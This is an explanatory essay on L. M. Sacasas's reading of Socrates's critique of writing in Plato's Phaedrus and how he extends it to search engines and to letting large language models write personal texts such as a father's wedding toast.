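# L. M. Sacasas on memory, Plato's Phaedrus and handing remembering to machines

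## What does Socrates say against writing, and how does Sacasas read it?

L. M. Sacasas is an American essayist who writes about how technology affects moral and intellectual life. Since at least 2011 he has often returned to a short passage near the end of Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from around 370 BCE, in which Socrates warns that people who rely on writing will stop using their memories. Sacasas thinks the warning describes a real loss. He applied it first to search engines and later to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and respond to requests in writing.

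The argument depends on whether people keep what they know in external or internal memory. External memory is anything outside a person that stores what they would otherwise have to remember, such as a book, a search engine, an LLM or a phone's contact list. Internal memory is what a person can recall without consulting anything, such as a childhood phone number they can still recite.

Sacasas started his blog, The Frailest Thing, in the summer of 2009 and ran it for ten years. In *About*, he traces the name to Blaise Pascal, who called life the frailest thing in the world. A newsletter, The Convivial Society, followed. In an interview, *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, Sacasas explained that its title honours *Tools for Conviviality* by the social critic Ivan Illich and also alludes to *The Technological Society* by Jacques Ellul, who influenced Illich. From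 Illich he takes a distinction between tools that build a person's skill and tools that leave the person dependent. A map and compass train people to find their way, he said in the interview, while GPS leaves many of them unable to cross their own town without it. He is executive director of the Christian Study Center in Gainesville, Florida, holds a master's degree in theological studies, and was later a doctoral candidate working on the political thinker Hannah Arendt.

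### Theuth and Thamus

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, as translated by Alexander Nehamas and Paul Woodruff, Socrates and his friend Phaedrus talk at length about love and rhetoric before Socrates asks what makes writing good or bad. He answers with a story he says he heard from the ancients. A god named Theuth has invented number, geometry, astronomy, checkers, dice and, above all, writing. He shows his arts to Thamus, the king of Egypt, and urges him to spread them among the Egyptians. He promises that writing will make them wiser and improve their memory. Thamus replies that the inventor of an art is the wrong person to judge what it will do to its users. He says that Theuth, as the father of writing, is so fond of it that he credits it with the opposite of its real effect.

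The king's reply (274e to 275b in the standard numbering of Plato's text) is only a few lines long, but it contains three separate complaints. Any one of them could be false even if the others were true.

Socrates' plainest objection is that people who trust in writing will stop exercising their memories, which will then weaken. This is a prediction about habit, and in principle someone could test it.

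Thamus then tells Theuth that he has invented "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding," in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation of Plato's *Phaedrus*. This claim would hold even if nobody's memory weakened. Reminding happens when an outside sign brings something back to a person's mind. A page of lecture notes can bring the lecture back to someone who attended and followed it, but it does little for anybody else. A moment later, Socrates himself concludes that written words are useful only for reminding a person who already knows the subject.

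Thamus's last complaint is that readers will take in many things without a teacher and seem knowledgeable, to themselves as well as others, while remaining mostly ignorant. He adds that such people are hard to get along with. This complaint is less about memory than about instruction, and even a reader with an excellent memory could have the same fault.

Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories. Socrates tells him to consider whether the story is right rather than where it comes from, and Phaedrus concedes and agrees with the king.

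Socrates then adds his own charge, comparing writing to painting (275d–e). Painted figures look alive but keep a solemn silence when questioned, and a written text likewise keeps saying the same thing forever. It reaches both people who understand it and people who have no business with it, and it cannot adapt to either. When someone attacks it unfairly, it needs its father, the author, to defend it. Socrates prefers discourse "written down, with knowledge, in the soul of the listener", which can answer for itself. In practice, that means a teacher talking with a learner.

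Sacasas does not take up Socrates's complaint that a written text cannot answer questions. His 2024 essay *Re-sourcing the Mind* quotes Thamus's speech and goes no further in the dialogue, and a 2011 post on The Frailest Thing does not use the complaint either. The omission probably suits his purposes, because an LLM does reply to questions and will put the same point differently for a different reader. Since he never makes the complaint, the fact that the new machines talk back is no objection to him. But a reader who knew only the lines he quotes might suppose that Socrates's alternative to writing was learning things by heart, when it was good conversation.

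### What Plato meant by memory

Plato held that we learn the highest truths by recollecting what the soul already knew (*anamnesis* in Greek). In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates says the soul once travelled with a god and saw the things that truly are, the unchanging realities that Plato's readers call the forms. A philosopher returns to them through memory. Sutherland (2022), in *Plato's Prescription*, a study of what media theorists have made of the dialogue, reads Thamus's speech in this light. On this reading, a person who relies on scrolls is looking for knowledge in the wrong place, because a person reaches truths within the soul through genuine memory, while reminding only recovers statements from an outside surface.

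Sacasas made a similar point in 2011, while discussing Jim Holt's review of *The Shallows*, Nicholas Carr's book about the internet and the mind. Both Holt and Carr mention the *Phaedrus*. Sacasas observed that the passage is usually brought up as a "straw man", to show that worries about new technology are silly, and he blamed a "silent equivocation" over the word memory. People first borrowed the human word for a computer's storage capacity, then began to think of their own memory as storage too. On that view Socrates does look silly, because it shouldn't matter whether information is kept in a head or on a shelf, as long as it is safe and anyone can get at it. Memory mattered to Plato because it was the way to truth. Sacasas does not ask his readers to believe in the forms, only to notice that Socrates was worried about something other than storage. He also has further reasons, which don't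 depend on Plato's metaphysics, for thinking that memory does more than store.

Sacasas's reading persuasively explains why the passage reads so badly today, but it is a little less secure as an interpretation of Thamus. Thamus talks about forgetfulness and lack of practice, which a person could worry about without any theory of the soul. His word for memory is the ordinary one, *mnēmē*, rather than *anamnesis*, which appears earlier in the dialogue, at 249c. The translation in Sacasas's 2024 essay makes the difference harder to see, because in it Thamus calls writing a receipt "for recollection, not for memory." "Recollection" is the usual English translation of *anamnesis*, which writing cannot give on Sacasas's reading, but Thamus's Greek word here is *hypomnēsis*, which means "reminding."

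Plato does not always set external reminders against memory. Sutherland points out that at 249c Socrates praises the man who uses reminders rightly, since the sight of beautiful things can lead a soul back to what it once saw. Sutherland grants that these reminders are not written ones. Still, if an outside sign can help with the highest kind of remembering, it is hard to attribute to Plato a general rule against external memory.

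### Panic, warning, or half the picture

In *Re-sourcing the Mind*, Sacasas compares the passage to a Rorschach inkblot test, in which people see what they are already disposed to see. Some readers see the first "moral panic", or exaggerated alarm, over a new technology. They argue that because Plato was wrong about writing, today's critics of technology must be wrong too. Others think Plato was basically right. Sacasas then turns to the American media critic Neil Postman, who accepts that writing does harm but still finds fault with Thamus.

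Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble* recalls the dismissive reading as a favourite "gotcha" of technology enthusiasts in the late 2000s and early 2010s. They liked to pair Socrates with Johannes Trithemius, an abbot who wrote a treatise praising scribes in 1492 and then bypassed them himself. Charles Ess (2026), an emeritus professor at the University of Oslo, calls the use of the passage as an example of moral panic "deeply mistaken" and dates it to about 2012 in a posting headed *new chapter on the Phaedrus, new media technologies, analogies for AI*. In an earlier mailing-list exchange, *history of Plato's Phaedrus as example of moral / media panic*, he had accepted that a text from 1997 came close. Sacasas was already complaining about the straw man in 2011, so the dismissive reading seems somewhat older than the "moral panic" label.

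Sacasas replies in one line of a footnote that even if Plato was wrong about writing, the conclusion about later critics does not follow. He is plainly right on the logic, because whether writing weakened memory in Athens does not settle whether an LLM weakens anything now.

But the people who tell the story may not mean it as a deduction. They may mean that critics have raised this sort of alarm many times, that it has usually come to nothing, and that the next alarm therefore deserves less weight. That is a reasonable way to argue, and the footnote does not address it. It depends, though, on the past alarms having been false, and the one in the *Phaedrus* may have been accurate, even if later generations judged the harm well worth suffering.

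That is roughly Postman's view of Thamus. In his book *Technopoly*, he argued that writing did damage memory and create false wisdom, as Thamus predicted. But he thought Thamus was wrong to see writing as only a burden and failed to imagine its benefits, and he called him a one-eyed prophet. Postman also thought that his own time had far more to fear from "zealous Theuths", who see what a technology will do and cannot imagine what it will undo. Sacasas discussed this in *Winners, Losers, and One-Eyed Prophets* (The Frailest Thing, 2019) and concluded that we should look with both eyes open. In 2024 he repeats this and adds that it is easier said than done.

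Postman is somewhat hard on Thamus. In the translation Sacasas quotes, "a burden to society" describes people who wrongly believe they are wise, not writing as a whole. In the other two translations, Thamus says only that such people will be difficult company. Socrates also mentions that Thamus said much for and against each of the arts, too much to repeat, so Thamus may have seen benefits in writing that Socrates left out.

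There is also a problem with Postman's confidence that the damage to memory is "demonstrable". First Things' *Memory and Writing* cites the anthropologist Jack Goody, who found that word-for-word memorization appears only in societies that have writing. Oral societies lack the techniques for it and don't need it, because an oral poem has no fixed original for a performer to reproduce. Writing therefore made one demanding kind of memory possible. It may still have harmed other kinds, since exact recall is only one thing memory does, and an oral poet may remember a great deal without remembering it verbatim. But the spread of literacy is not enough to show that memory declined.

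Sacasas presents Postman's reading as the balanced one, though his own essay is mostly about the losses. He says that Plato "correctly observed" that writing moves memory outside the person, and that Plato was ahead of his time. Sacasas's thesis is that our long habit of keeping memory outside ourselves makes it seem reasonable to let an LLM write for us. For that to hold, Thamus must have been right that writing does harm, but he need not have been right about how the harm compares with the benefits.

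### The author of the complaint

Enthusiasts point out the irony that Plato put this argument against writing in writing. That is a weak objection to the argument itself, since a person can use a tool and describe its dangers accurately, as Sacasas does in his newsletter. But it does raise a fair question about what Plato intended. Rebecca Newberger Goldstein, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, suggests that he had misgivings about writing and devised the written dialogue, a kind of philosophical theatre, in response to them. Sutherland goes further. He thinks readers should notice that the *Phaedrus* fails its own test, because it cannot answer their questions, and that noticing this pushes them to think about how they are reading. He also supposes that Plato meant his dialogues to be read aloud in the Academy, his school, where people could discuss them.

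Thamus is a character in a story told by Socrates, who is himself a character in Plato's dialogue, and Phaedrus tells Socrates that he invents such stories. Sutherland cautions against assuming that Plato believed whatever his Socrates says. Sacasas is careful at first, describing a critique that Plato "expresses through Socrates", but later he writes of what Plato argued. The claim that writing only reminds can safely be attributed to Socrates, who endorses it in his own voice, but there is less evidence that Plato held it.

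Sutherland's main complaint is that media theorists have turned the passage into an origin myth for their own field. Plato had no concept of a "medium" in their sense, and the text counts as the first of its kind partly because it happened to survive. Sacasas comes close to doing the same when he calls the *Phaedrus* the founding text of technology criticism, although he admits in a footnote that he is being somewhat facetious. Other writers have also gone back to the passage to make sense of LLMs, including "countless Substack essayists", as the philosopher Eric Schliesser remarks in *On The Governance of LLMs, and The University (of Chicago)*.

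Quotations of the passage tend to leave out the discussion around it. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates says that writing speeches isn't shameful, but speaking or writing badly is. Later he finds the same fault in books and in spoken recitations that allow no questions. He also lets the wise man write, partly for amusement and partly to store up reminders for a forgetful old age and for anyone who follows the same path.

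Sutherland finds an example in another of Plato's dialogues, the *Theaetetus*. Euclid of Megara hears about one of Socrates's conversations and makes notes as soon as he gets home. Later he writes the whole thing out from memory. Whenever he is in Athens, he asks Socrates about the parts he could not remember, then corrects the text at home. Euclid relies on external memory at every stage, but Thamus would have had trouble objecting, because Euclid keeps exercising his own memory and returning to the man who can answer him. Sacasas objects to a different sort of user, who consults the record but has little in memory for it to bring back.

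## Why does Sacasas think a search engine cannot replace memory?

By 2011 some well-known writers were happy to stop remembering things. Clive Thompson, a technology writer for *Wired*, said he had "almost given up making an effort to remember anything" because he could look things up online instantly. David Brooks of the *New York Times* described search tools as servants who would carry the burden for him. Holt (2011) quoted both men in *Smarter, Happier, More Productive*, a review of Nicholas Carr's *The Shallows* for the London Review of Books.

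Carr believed that heavy internet use was changing people's brains for the worse. Holt doubted much of this and thought the web probably sharpened more mental skills than it dulled. He also complained that Carr never explained why it is better to remember information than to look it up online. Holt himself thought the reason was creativity. Sacasas wrote about Holt's review on The Frailest Thing that March and used it to make a more general argument.

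### Memory as storage

Sacasas argues that memory does more than store information, so a search engine cannot replace it just by storing information better. Sacasas complained that people applied the word "memory" to computers and then came to see their own memory as storage too. If memory were only storage, a fact would be as good on a server as in a head, and the only difference would be access, which a search engine provides far better than a brain.

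The historical part of this is doubtful, because people compared memory to a container long before computers. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares memory to a block of wax, and later the mind to an aviary full of birds. Augustine, whom Sacasas mentions for connecting memory with our understanding of God, described it as a palace full of treasures. Computers probably strengthened a picture that people already had. But this does little to weaken Sacasas's argument, since the picture could be wrong wherever it came from.

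The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom Holt quotes, raises a harder problem. Computers find items by address, while brains find them by association, so someone trying to name the founder of phenomenology may remember that the name starts with an H and come up with Heidegger instead of Husserl. Marcus points out that a search engine does both, building associations on top of items stored at fixed addresses. Sacasas therefore can't just say that brains connect things while machines only store them. Carr answered that the web's connections "are not our connections," but Holt called this bluster. Sacasas needs an example of something connections can do only inside a person.

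### Poincaré and the omnibus

Holt's example is the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had been working for weeks on what he called Fuchsian functions when he left on a geological trip and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He checked the idea when he got home. Poincaré guessed that his mind had gone on combining ideas without his knowledge. Holt concludes that deliberately looking things up cannot do this, and Sacasas takes the story as further evidence that memory is more than storage.

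The story shows that a person can make a connection without looking for it. Poincaré was not consulting anything or even trying to solve the problem, so he had asked no question that a search engine could have answered.

Poincaré's story shows much less about people who look things up. It is one man's recollection, and the unconscious combining is his own conjecture. Nobody knows whether he would have had fewer such moments with a search engine. He was also unusual, since according to Holt he could remember the exact page and line where he had read something. Yet Poincaré called his memory "not bad" and thought that a feeling for the order of an argument mattered more. What he combined on the omnibus was mostly his own work from the previous weeks, not facts he had memorized. He insisted that these moments come only after days of seemingly fruitless effort, so the lesson could just as well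 be to work hard on problems.

### A quiz show and a poem

Sacasas has a better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone being a genius. In *How to Think About Memory and Technology*, he quotes an older post of his complaining that people approach knowledge as if life were a game of *Jeopardy*, the American quiz show. Krycho's *The Cost of Google as Memory Prosthesis* probably lists the same post, with the subtitle "Why Life Isn't a Game of Jeopardy." Contestants need only produce separate facts, and a fact is equally correct whether it comes from memory or a phone. Sacasas thinks most of the value of knowledge lies in how the things we know relate to each other. They let us "understand in light of," by which he means using what we already know to make sense of what is in front of us.

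A few lines from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock" (1915) illustrate this. Prufrock is a timid man who cannot bring himself to speak his mind to a woman. He wonders if it would have been worthwhile "to have squeezed the universe into a ball" and to announce, "I am Lazarus, come from the dead." A reader who has never heard of Lazarus can look him up in seconds and learn that Jesus raised him from the dead.

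The ball is harder to recognize. It comes from Andrew Marvell's "To His Coy Mistress," in which a confident lover urges a woman to roll their strength and sweetness "up into one ball" while they are still young. A reader who remembers Marvell will notice that a man who can't make a proposition is borrowing from one who could. Other readers will see one more odd image in a poem full of them and have no reason to search for its source. A footnote would help, but an editor needs to have both poems in mind to write it.

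Puddifoot and O'Donnell, in *Human Memory and the Limits of Technology in Education*, describe a similar problem in science. A student who wants to know how diseases spread will search for terms about disease. The results are unlikely to mention population growth in ecology, even though diseases and populations both grow exponentially when nothing limits them. The student would have to suspect the connection already in order to search for it.

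Puddifoot and O'Donnell also explain how memory might supply the connection. The hippocampus, a brain region, first records new experiences. During sleep it replays them to the neocortex, which links them to older memories. The details tend to fade, while what the memories have in common remains. This takes at least one night and perhaps months, so a fact that a student glances at and files away may be forgotten before the links form. They draw on earlier research and did not test students themselves, so it is uncertain how much students lose. Still, they offer Sacasas a mechanism with more evidence behind it than Poincaré's guess.

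In *Don't Offload Your Memory Quite Yet*, Sacasas finds more support in the work of the cognitive scientist Daniel Willingham. Willingham says readers use background knowledge to fill gaps writers leave and to interpret ambiguous sentences. This knowledge also lets them treat several items as one, which leaves more room in working memory, the small amount a person can hold in mind at once. Someone who had to look all this up would lose track of the sentence while searching.

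Sacasas doesn't mind forgetting phone numbers, and neither do Puddifoot and O'Donnell. Nobody can work out a person's number from their name, so there is no pattern to learn.

The point about search terms applies less strongly to LLMs. A student can ask one what else grows like an epidemic, and a reader can paste in Eliot's lines and ask what they allude to. They still have to think of asking, but they no longer need to suspect the answer beforehand.

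### Thompson's case for looking things up

Thompson later defended the habit in his book *Smarter Than You Think*, which The Marginalian's *"Tip-of-the-Tongue Syndrome"* excerpted at length in 2013. He agrees with Socrates that few people now recite long passages from memory. But he thinks Socrates failed to foresee how many connections people could make once they had access to more information than one person can remember.

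People already rely on each other in this way. The psychologist Daniel Wegner noticed that couples divide up remembering, and he called the result "transactive memory." Thompson treats a search engine as another partner, one that often provides more than he asked for. He once wanted to know which part of Pakistan had seen many American drone strikes. A colleague would have said "Waziristan," but the web also gave him a chart showing that strikes had risen from 1 a year to 122, and a summary of what residents thought about them.

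This is a good answer to the claim that people who search find only what they were looking for. But Thompson already had a rough picture of Pakistan for the chart to fit into, and he says the search reinforced it. He also agrees with Sacasas that sudden insights depend on information you already remember: "You can't be googling the info; it's got to be inside you." In an earlier *Wired* column, quoted in CBS News' *The Cost of Outsourcing Your Memory*, he called himself a genius when online and wondered if he was "mentally crippled" offline.

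Thompson finds it reassuring that people seem to remember what interests them. In a 1979 experiment, baseball fans recalled significantly more of a description of a fictitious half inning than people who knew little about the game. He concludes that we mostly hand over the dull things to machines.

The experiment supports Sacasas at least as well. The fans could fit the details into what they already knew about baseball. Willingham also says that knowing facts makes it easier to learn more. Someone who looks everything up from the start may never know enough about a subject to become interested in it. Thompson recognizes that getting people to care about difficult things is a problem, though he thinks it is much older than the internet.

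Sacasas says less about scale. Nobody can memorize a library, and a person who reads widely, remembers the gist and searches for the details later may make connections that someone who remembers a few books well would miss.

### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers would go further than Thompson and deny that an outside record is always outside the mind. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) defend "active externalism", based on the part a person's surroundings play in driving thought. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and, the philosopher Brie Gertler explains, writes down things that most people would simply remember. He wants to visit a museum, finds in his notebook that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers say, in a passage reproduced in Philosophy Now's *The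 Notebook*, that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

In *What is Google Doing to Us?*, Carter and Gordon (2017) rely on a parity principle, by which something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside. They apply this to a person who stores everything new on a phone and gradually stops using biological memory, and see no good reason to deny that this person's memories are now on the phone. If they are right, Sacasas cannot object to external memory merely because it is external.

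Sacasas's argument about storage suggests a good reply to the Otto example. Otto needs only a museum's address, and a notebook can store an isolated fact like that as well as a brain can. But the notebook can't make him notice an echo of Marvell in a line of Eliot, because it does nothing while it is closed. The parity principle requires the notebook to do what memory does, and it does only part of that.

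Otto also wrote his notebook himself, while a search engine mostly returns things its user never learned. Carter and Gordon mention Calvisius Sabinus, a Roman who thought he deserved the credit when his slaves recited epic poetry they had memorized. He had easy access to the poems but didn't know a verse. Carter and Gordon don't count all access as knowledge either, because they think it depends on how a person interacts with the information.

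But this reply works only against tools that don't make connections. Suppose someone built a device that went through a person's notes overnight and brought up the right line of Marvell without being asked. The parity principle would support calling that memory. Sacasas would then need an objection unrelated to storage.

### Which memories to keep

Sacasas suggests a reason in *How to Think About Memory and Technology*, which he probably wrote in late 2016, since it recommends an essay by the philosopher John Danaher that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published on September 24 of that year. Sacasas was responding to the psychologist Salma Noreen, who had advised readers to focus on what they had gained from the internet. He accepts that everyone has to keep some memory outside themselves and may benefit from doing so. He then asks how we should decide which memories to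 keep.

Sacasas looks to Jews, Christians and Muslims for guidance because they have long memorized scripture. The critic George Steiner wrote that people in Protestant countries used to absorb the Bible, prayers and hymns in childhood, and that the words shaped how they thought. Steiner liked the phrase "by heart" because it suggested the "organic, inward presentness of meaning." Sacasas observes that an app can now display any passage in a hundred translations, but he thinks having the app is very different from having the passage by heart.

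Sacasas says this difference is best, and perhaps only, learned by experience. That may be true, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who hasn't had the experience. He also gives the moral reason that learning something by heart means submitting to something beyond one's own whims. A religious person already has grounds for doing that with scripture, but other people would still have to decide which texts deserve it.

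Scripture is also an awkward example for his larger argument. Puddifoot and O'Donnell value memory partly because it drops exact details and keeps the general pattern. A person who memorizes a psalm is trying to keep the exact words, which an app does better. One reason to memorize them anyway is that readers often need something close to the exact words to notice an echo, as with Marvell's ball. Steiner, too, thought that people who knew the Bible well picked up allusions to it.

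Sacasas also recommends a more general distinction, which he takes from Danaher's essay. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, who made the distinction, calls an abacus a complementary artifact because skilled users can eventually picture the beads and do sums without it. He calls a calculator competitive because it multiplies 1,237 by 456 immediately but leaves someone who loses it no better at multiplication than before, and possibly worse. In Nautilus, Krakauer also counts GPS as competitive.

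Sacasas praises this distinction but does not use it to answer his own question. It also works better for classifying habits than objects, since the same printed psalm is complementary for someone who memorizes it and competitive for someone who looks it up every time.

Danaher finds Krakauer's distinction useful but too simple. He thinks much better with a notepad and pen and could not replace them with a mental version, yet they don't do his thinking for him. He adds that tools change the tasks people face. Someone with a to-do list has to write, keep and check it, while someone without one has to search their memory. The change may free people for something more worthwhile, as he believes books did. But he warns against laughing at Socrates and then welcoming every new tool, because machines that outdid people at every mental task might leave them nothing better to do. Sacasas can therefore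 use Krakauer's test to identify which abilities a person would lose along with a tool, but not to decide which of them are worth keeping.

### Forgetting what one meant to do

Sacasas wrote about another kind of forgetting in *The Waters of Lethe Flow From Our Digital Streams*, a March 2025 essay in The Convivial Society. He describes picking up a device to do something and, several minutes later, no longer remembering what it was. He also describes sitting down for a short evening break and scrolling for hours without getting to what one wanted to do.

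Sacasas calls this state lethargy, a word that comes from the Greek *lēthē*, "forgetfulness," and *argos*, "idle." He looked into its history because he had once heard that words are repositories of cultural memory. Lethe is also a river of the underworld. In Plato's *Republic*, souls about to return to life drink from the River of Forgetfulness, and the unwise drink too much. Sacasas thinks we also drink too much from our digital streams.

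Sacasas's earlier criticism was about forgetting what we have outsourced and about the difference between knowing something by heart and knowing how to find it. He still thinks that matters, but he says his concern here is different. He now worries about people losing sight of "who we are and what we ought to be about." He says they need to keep a vision of the good in mind. He calls this practice *anamnesis*, a word he borrows from Plato, though he admits he is improvising on Plato's idea.

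The cause is also different. People forget phone numbers because their phones store them, but they forget their purposes, which no phone stores, because a feed holds their attention until the evening is over. Sacasas says that tools of external memory have produced this forgetfulness "by a straightforward logic," but a feed would be just as absorbing if it stored nothing for the user. His argument here is mostly about attention, and he could have used television as an example. He had already connected attention and memory in *How to Think About Memory and Technology*, where he wrote that people without a goal are naturally distracted and people without a compelling reason to remember are naturally forgetful.

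The etymology of "lethargy" is not evidence about phones, and Sacasas mainly relies on readers to recognize the experiences he describes, as many probably will. But learning more by heart would not necessarily help them, since a person can know all the psalms and still waste an evening scrolling. A piece of external memory, such as a note on the desk listing what they sat down to do, might help more.

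## How does Sacasas connect lost memory with letting AI write for us?

Unlike a search engine, which finds what other people have written, an LLM writes something new on request, including things that people used to have to say for themselves. In *Re-sourcing the Mind*, Sacasas asks why anyone would let an LLM write for them when the words matter to them. He suspects that people have left so much of what they know in writing, and then online, that they feel they have little of their own to say.

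His main example is a father whom Matthew B. Crawford described in an essay for the *Hedgehog Review*. The father used ChatGPT to write a toast for his daughter's wedding. Sacasas doesn't judge him harshly. Writing is difficult, he says, and many people find it intimidating, especially when they have to express themselves in public. He also thinks technology companies clearly want people to use their products this way. During the 2024 Olympics, Google ran an advertisement in which a father uses Gemini to help his daughter write a fan letter to an athlete.

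### The argument in steps

Sacasas states his thesis in a sentence, but it depends on six claims, and he supports some of them much better than others.

1. Writing is a form of external memory. Hardly anyone would dispute this.
2. LLMs could not exist if nobody had written anything down. This is a plain fact about how they work.
3. Because people could rely on records, they kept less in memory. Sacasas asserts this and gives a rough history, but no real evidence.
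4. People need things in memory in order to find something to say. Sacasas argues for this, partly from ancient rhetoric.
5. People with little in memory feel incompetent when they have to express themselves. This is conjecture.
6. People who feel incompetent are more tempted to let an LLM find the words. This is also conjecture, though it is easy to believe.

Sacasas finds it obvious that LLMs depend on writing, and is more interested in what makes people willing to use them. He borrows the sociologist Peter Berger's idea of a plausibility structure, the social conditions that make a belief easy to hold. A religious belief, for instance, comes easily to someone whose neighbours all share it. Sacasas applies this to technology by asking, "What do I have to believe to adopt this or that new technology?" The father presumably believed that his own toast would be embarrassing, or at least worse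 than ChatGPT's. Sacasas thinks a poorly stocked memory makes people more ready to believe that.

Sacasas explains only briefly how memories emptied. He says literate people went on valuing memory for millennia, as oral cultures had, until digital databases took us past a critical threshold. The only person he cites in support is the playwright Richard Foreman, who saw educated people, himself included, becoming "pancake people", spread wide and thin by information they could get at the touch of a button. Many readers will recognize the feeling Foreman describes, but he could not know how much other people used to remember.

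The link between memory and feeling incompetent is weaker still. Sacasas calls it "my contention" and allows that the feeling may have many sources. In an earlier essay, he explained much the same feeling without bringing in memory. He followed Illich, who thought that schools, medicine and other modern institutions teach people that they are inadequate and need the services those institutions supply. Someone who had learned that lesson might want help with a toast no matter how many poems they knew. The two explanations could both be true, but Sacasas never says how much of the temptation comes from lost memory.

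He also notes in a footnote that using a technology can lead people to beliefs they would not otherwise hold. Getting a polished toast from ChatGPT in ten seconds may help convince a father that he could never have written one himself, and he may go back to ChatGPT for his next speech.

### Forms, emails and toasts

Sacasas objects to only some machine writing. He says much of what people write is soulless and bureaucratic, such as forms, thoughtless school exercises and endless email, and he finds it "perfectly reasonable" to adopt a tool that promises relief from these. In the earlier essay he observed that AI replaces people most easily where an institution had already made them work like machines, and he concluded, "Let the machine have everything that is stamped with its spirit."

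The information on a form would be the same whoever typed it in. But wedding guests want to hear from the bride's father in particular, so a toast that would suit any bride is a poor one, even if it is well written.

Many tasks fall somewhere between the two. Sacasas quotes Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, on performance reviews, which are boring to write but mean something when a person writes them. A manager who uses an LLM may produce a better-looking review without having spent an hour thinking about the employee. The fact that a task is boring is therefore not a reliable sign that it can be handed to a machine.

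Sacasas offers a better test in *Life Cannot Be Delegated* (2024), which takes its title from a line by the historian Lewis Mumford. He advises particular caution with tasks through which people express care, develop skill, relate to one another or take responsibility. He adds that people often do these things during mundane work, so an email to a grieving colleague would call for the same caution as the toast. Following Illich, he asks how much a person can delegate before what remains is no longer a full life. He expects the answer to vary from person to person and offers no general rule.

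The essay does not discuss memory, but its test shows that to write the toast himself, the father would have to go back over his daughter's life and decide what to tell. With ChatGPT he can have a toast without doing that. Sacasas mostly treats memory as something people need before they can find words, but trying to find words also gives them a reason to remember.

### The labor of articulation

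Sacasas calls the work of finding words the labor of articulation. He argues that this work shapes what a person thinks and feels. "Articulation is not dictation," he writes, rejecting the idea that a person begins with a finished thought or feeling and then looks for words to match it.

Suppose the father starts by writing that he is proud of his daughter. That is true but sounds like most toasts, so he tries to say what he is proud of. He remembers her at nine, giving up her place on a team so that a friend could play. He realizes that he admires her, which is a little different from being proud of her, and that he has never told her so. According to Sacasas, he did not already have that thought, lacking only the words for it, when he sat down.

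Sacasas says in a footnote that some readers will notice echoes of the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. Taylor argued that people change a confused feeling when they put it into words. Someone who comes to see their anger at a friend as envy, for example, no longer feels quite the same anger. But Taylor also thought people could describe their feelings wrongly, so a father who accepts ChatGPT's fluent account of what he feels may misunderstand his own feelings.

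The labor also involves other people, since a speaker has to be honest with the listener and pay attention to them. Sacasas borrows a phrase from the philosopher Talbot Brewer, who argued in unpublished remarks that dependence on LLMs takes the self "out of play". Sacasas heard about the remarks from a friend.

Sacasas connects memory with writing through classical rhetoric, which had five parts: invention (finding what to say), arrangement, style, memory and delivery. He says memory meant not only learning the finished speech but also having internal resources to draw on "in order to say anything at all." Ancient sources partly support this. The *Rhetorica ad Herennium*, a Roman handbook, mostly teaches speakers to remember material by attaching images to imagined places, but Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric, also valued memory for the stock of precedents, laws, sayings and facts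 it gives a speaker.

A Roman advocate needed that stock because he had to answer an opponent on the spot. The father has weeks to prepare a speech about someone he has known all her life. He probably has enough memories, but he may lack good toasts, stories and lines that would show him how to use them. If so, Sacasas has a point, though a narrower one than he makes. Or the father may just be out of practice at speaking.

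It is also unclear why borrowing words from ChatGPT is worse than reading scripture or poems at weddings, as people have long done. Sacasas himself wants us to stock our minds with other people's words. He would probably reply that a line someone has known for years has become part of how they see things, and that they choose it because it fits. That difference is real, but it has more to do with how a person uses a line than with where they found it. A father who searches online for a poem, reads twenty and recognizes what he means in one of them has done some of the labor too.

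### Other reasons for using an LLM

People turn to LLMs for reasons unrelated to how much they have memorized. A father who knows much of Shakespeare by heart might still use one to write a wedding toast because he left it until that morning.

Disability is a more serious case. Sacasas acknowledges that writing and articulation are not always the same thing, which helps his argument with some examples. Someone with dyslexia may know what they want to say, speak it aloud and have an LLM fix the spelling, and they have still done the articulating. Someone who has aphasia after a stroke has trouble finding the words themselves, so an LLM would take over some of the labor that Sacasas values. But if the alternative is to say nothing at the wedding, the LLM lets that person take part.

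Someone who uses an LLM to write in a second language may or may not be handing over the thinking. A father who composes his toast in Spanish and asks for an English version has already worked out what he wants to say. If he starts in English with only a vague idea, the LLM may supply his thoughts as well as his words.

None of this refutes Sacasas, who says only that the more inadequate people feel, the more tempting they will find LLMs. But it does mean we can't infer from a person's use of ChatGPT that their memory is poorly stocked.

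### When a draft helps, and when a chatbot answers

A draft can also make someone think. The father might read in ChatGPT's version that his daughter "lights up every room," know at once that this is wrong because she is shy, and finally see what he wants to say. The Templeton Foundation's *Plato Warned Us About ChatGPT* recommends that students use an LLM in similar ways, as a Socratic partner that tests their views or as a line editor that suggests changes to each sentence without replacing their writing.

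In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, Sacasas (2026) discusses similar advice from the writer Steven Johnson, who recommends using AI like a researcher, tutor and editor. Sacasas sides with a critic, Charley Johnson, who draws on two recent studies and argues that people can reject every suggestion and still reach a position they would not have reached alone, while feeling that they got there by themselves. He doesn't think asking the model for a counterargument helps, because that is another fluent framing the person didn't come up with.

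People also go to human editors and friends for help writing something they would not have come up with alone, though. The criticism holds only if the LLM's influence makes the result worse or goes unnoticed, and both may happen. The father who objects to "lights up every room" has noticed that phrase, but he may not notice that the toast's length and its closing advice about marriage also came from the draft.

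An LLM can reply and ask questions, unlike the written texts Socrates complained about. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) denies that this makes it a full partner in conversation, at least by the standards of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Chatbots adapt to what people type, but they do not reflect on the norms behind their own behaviour and change it accordingly.

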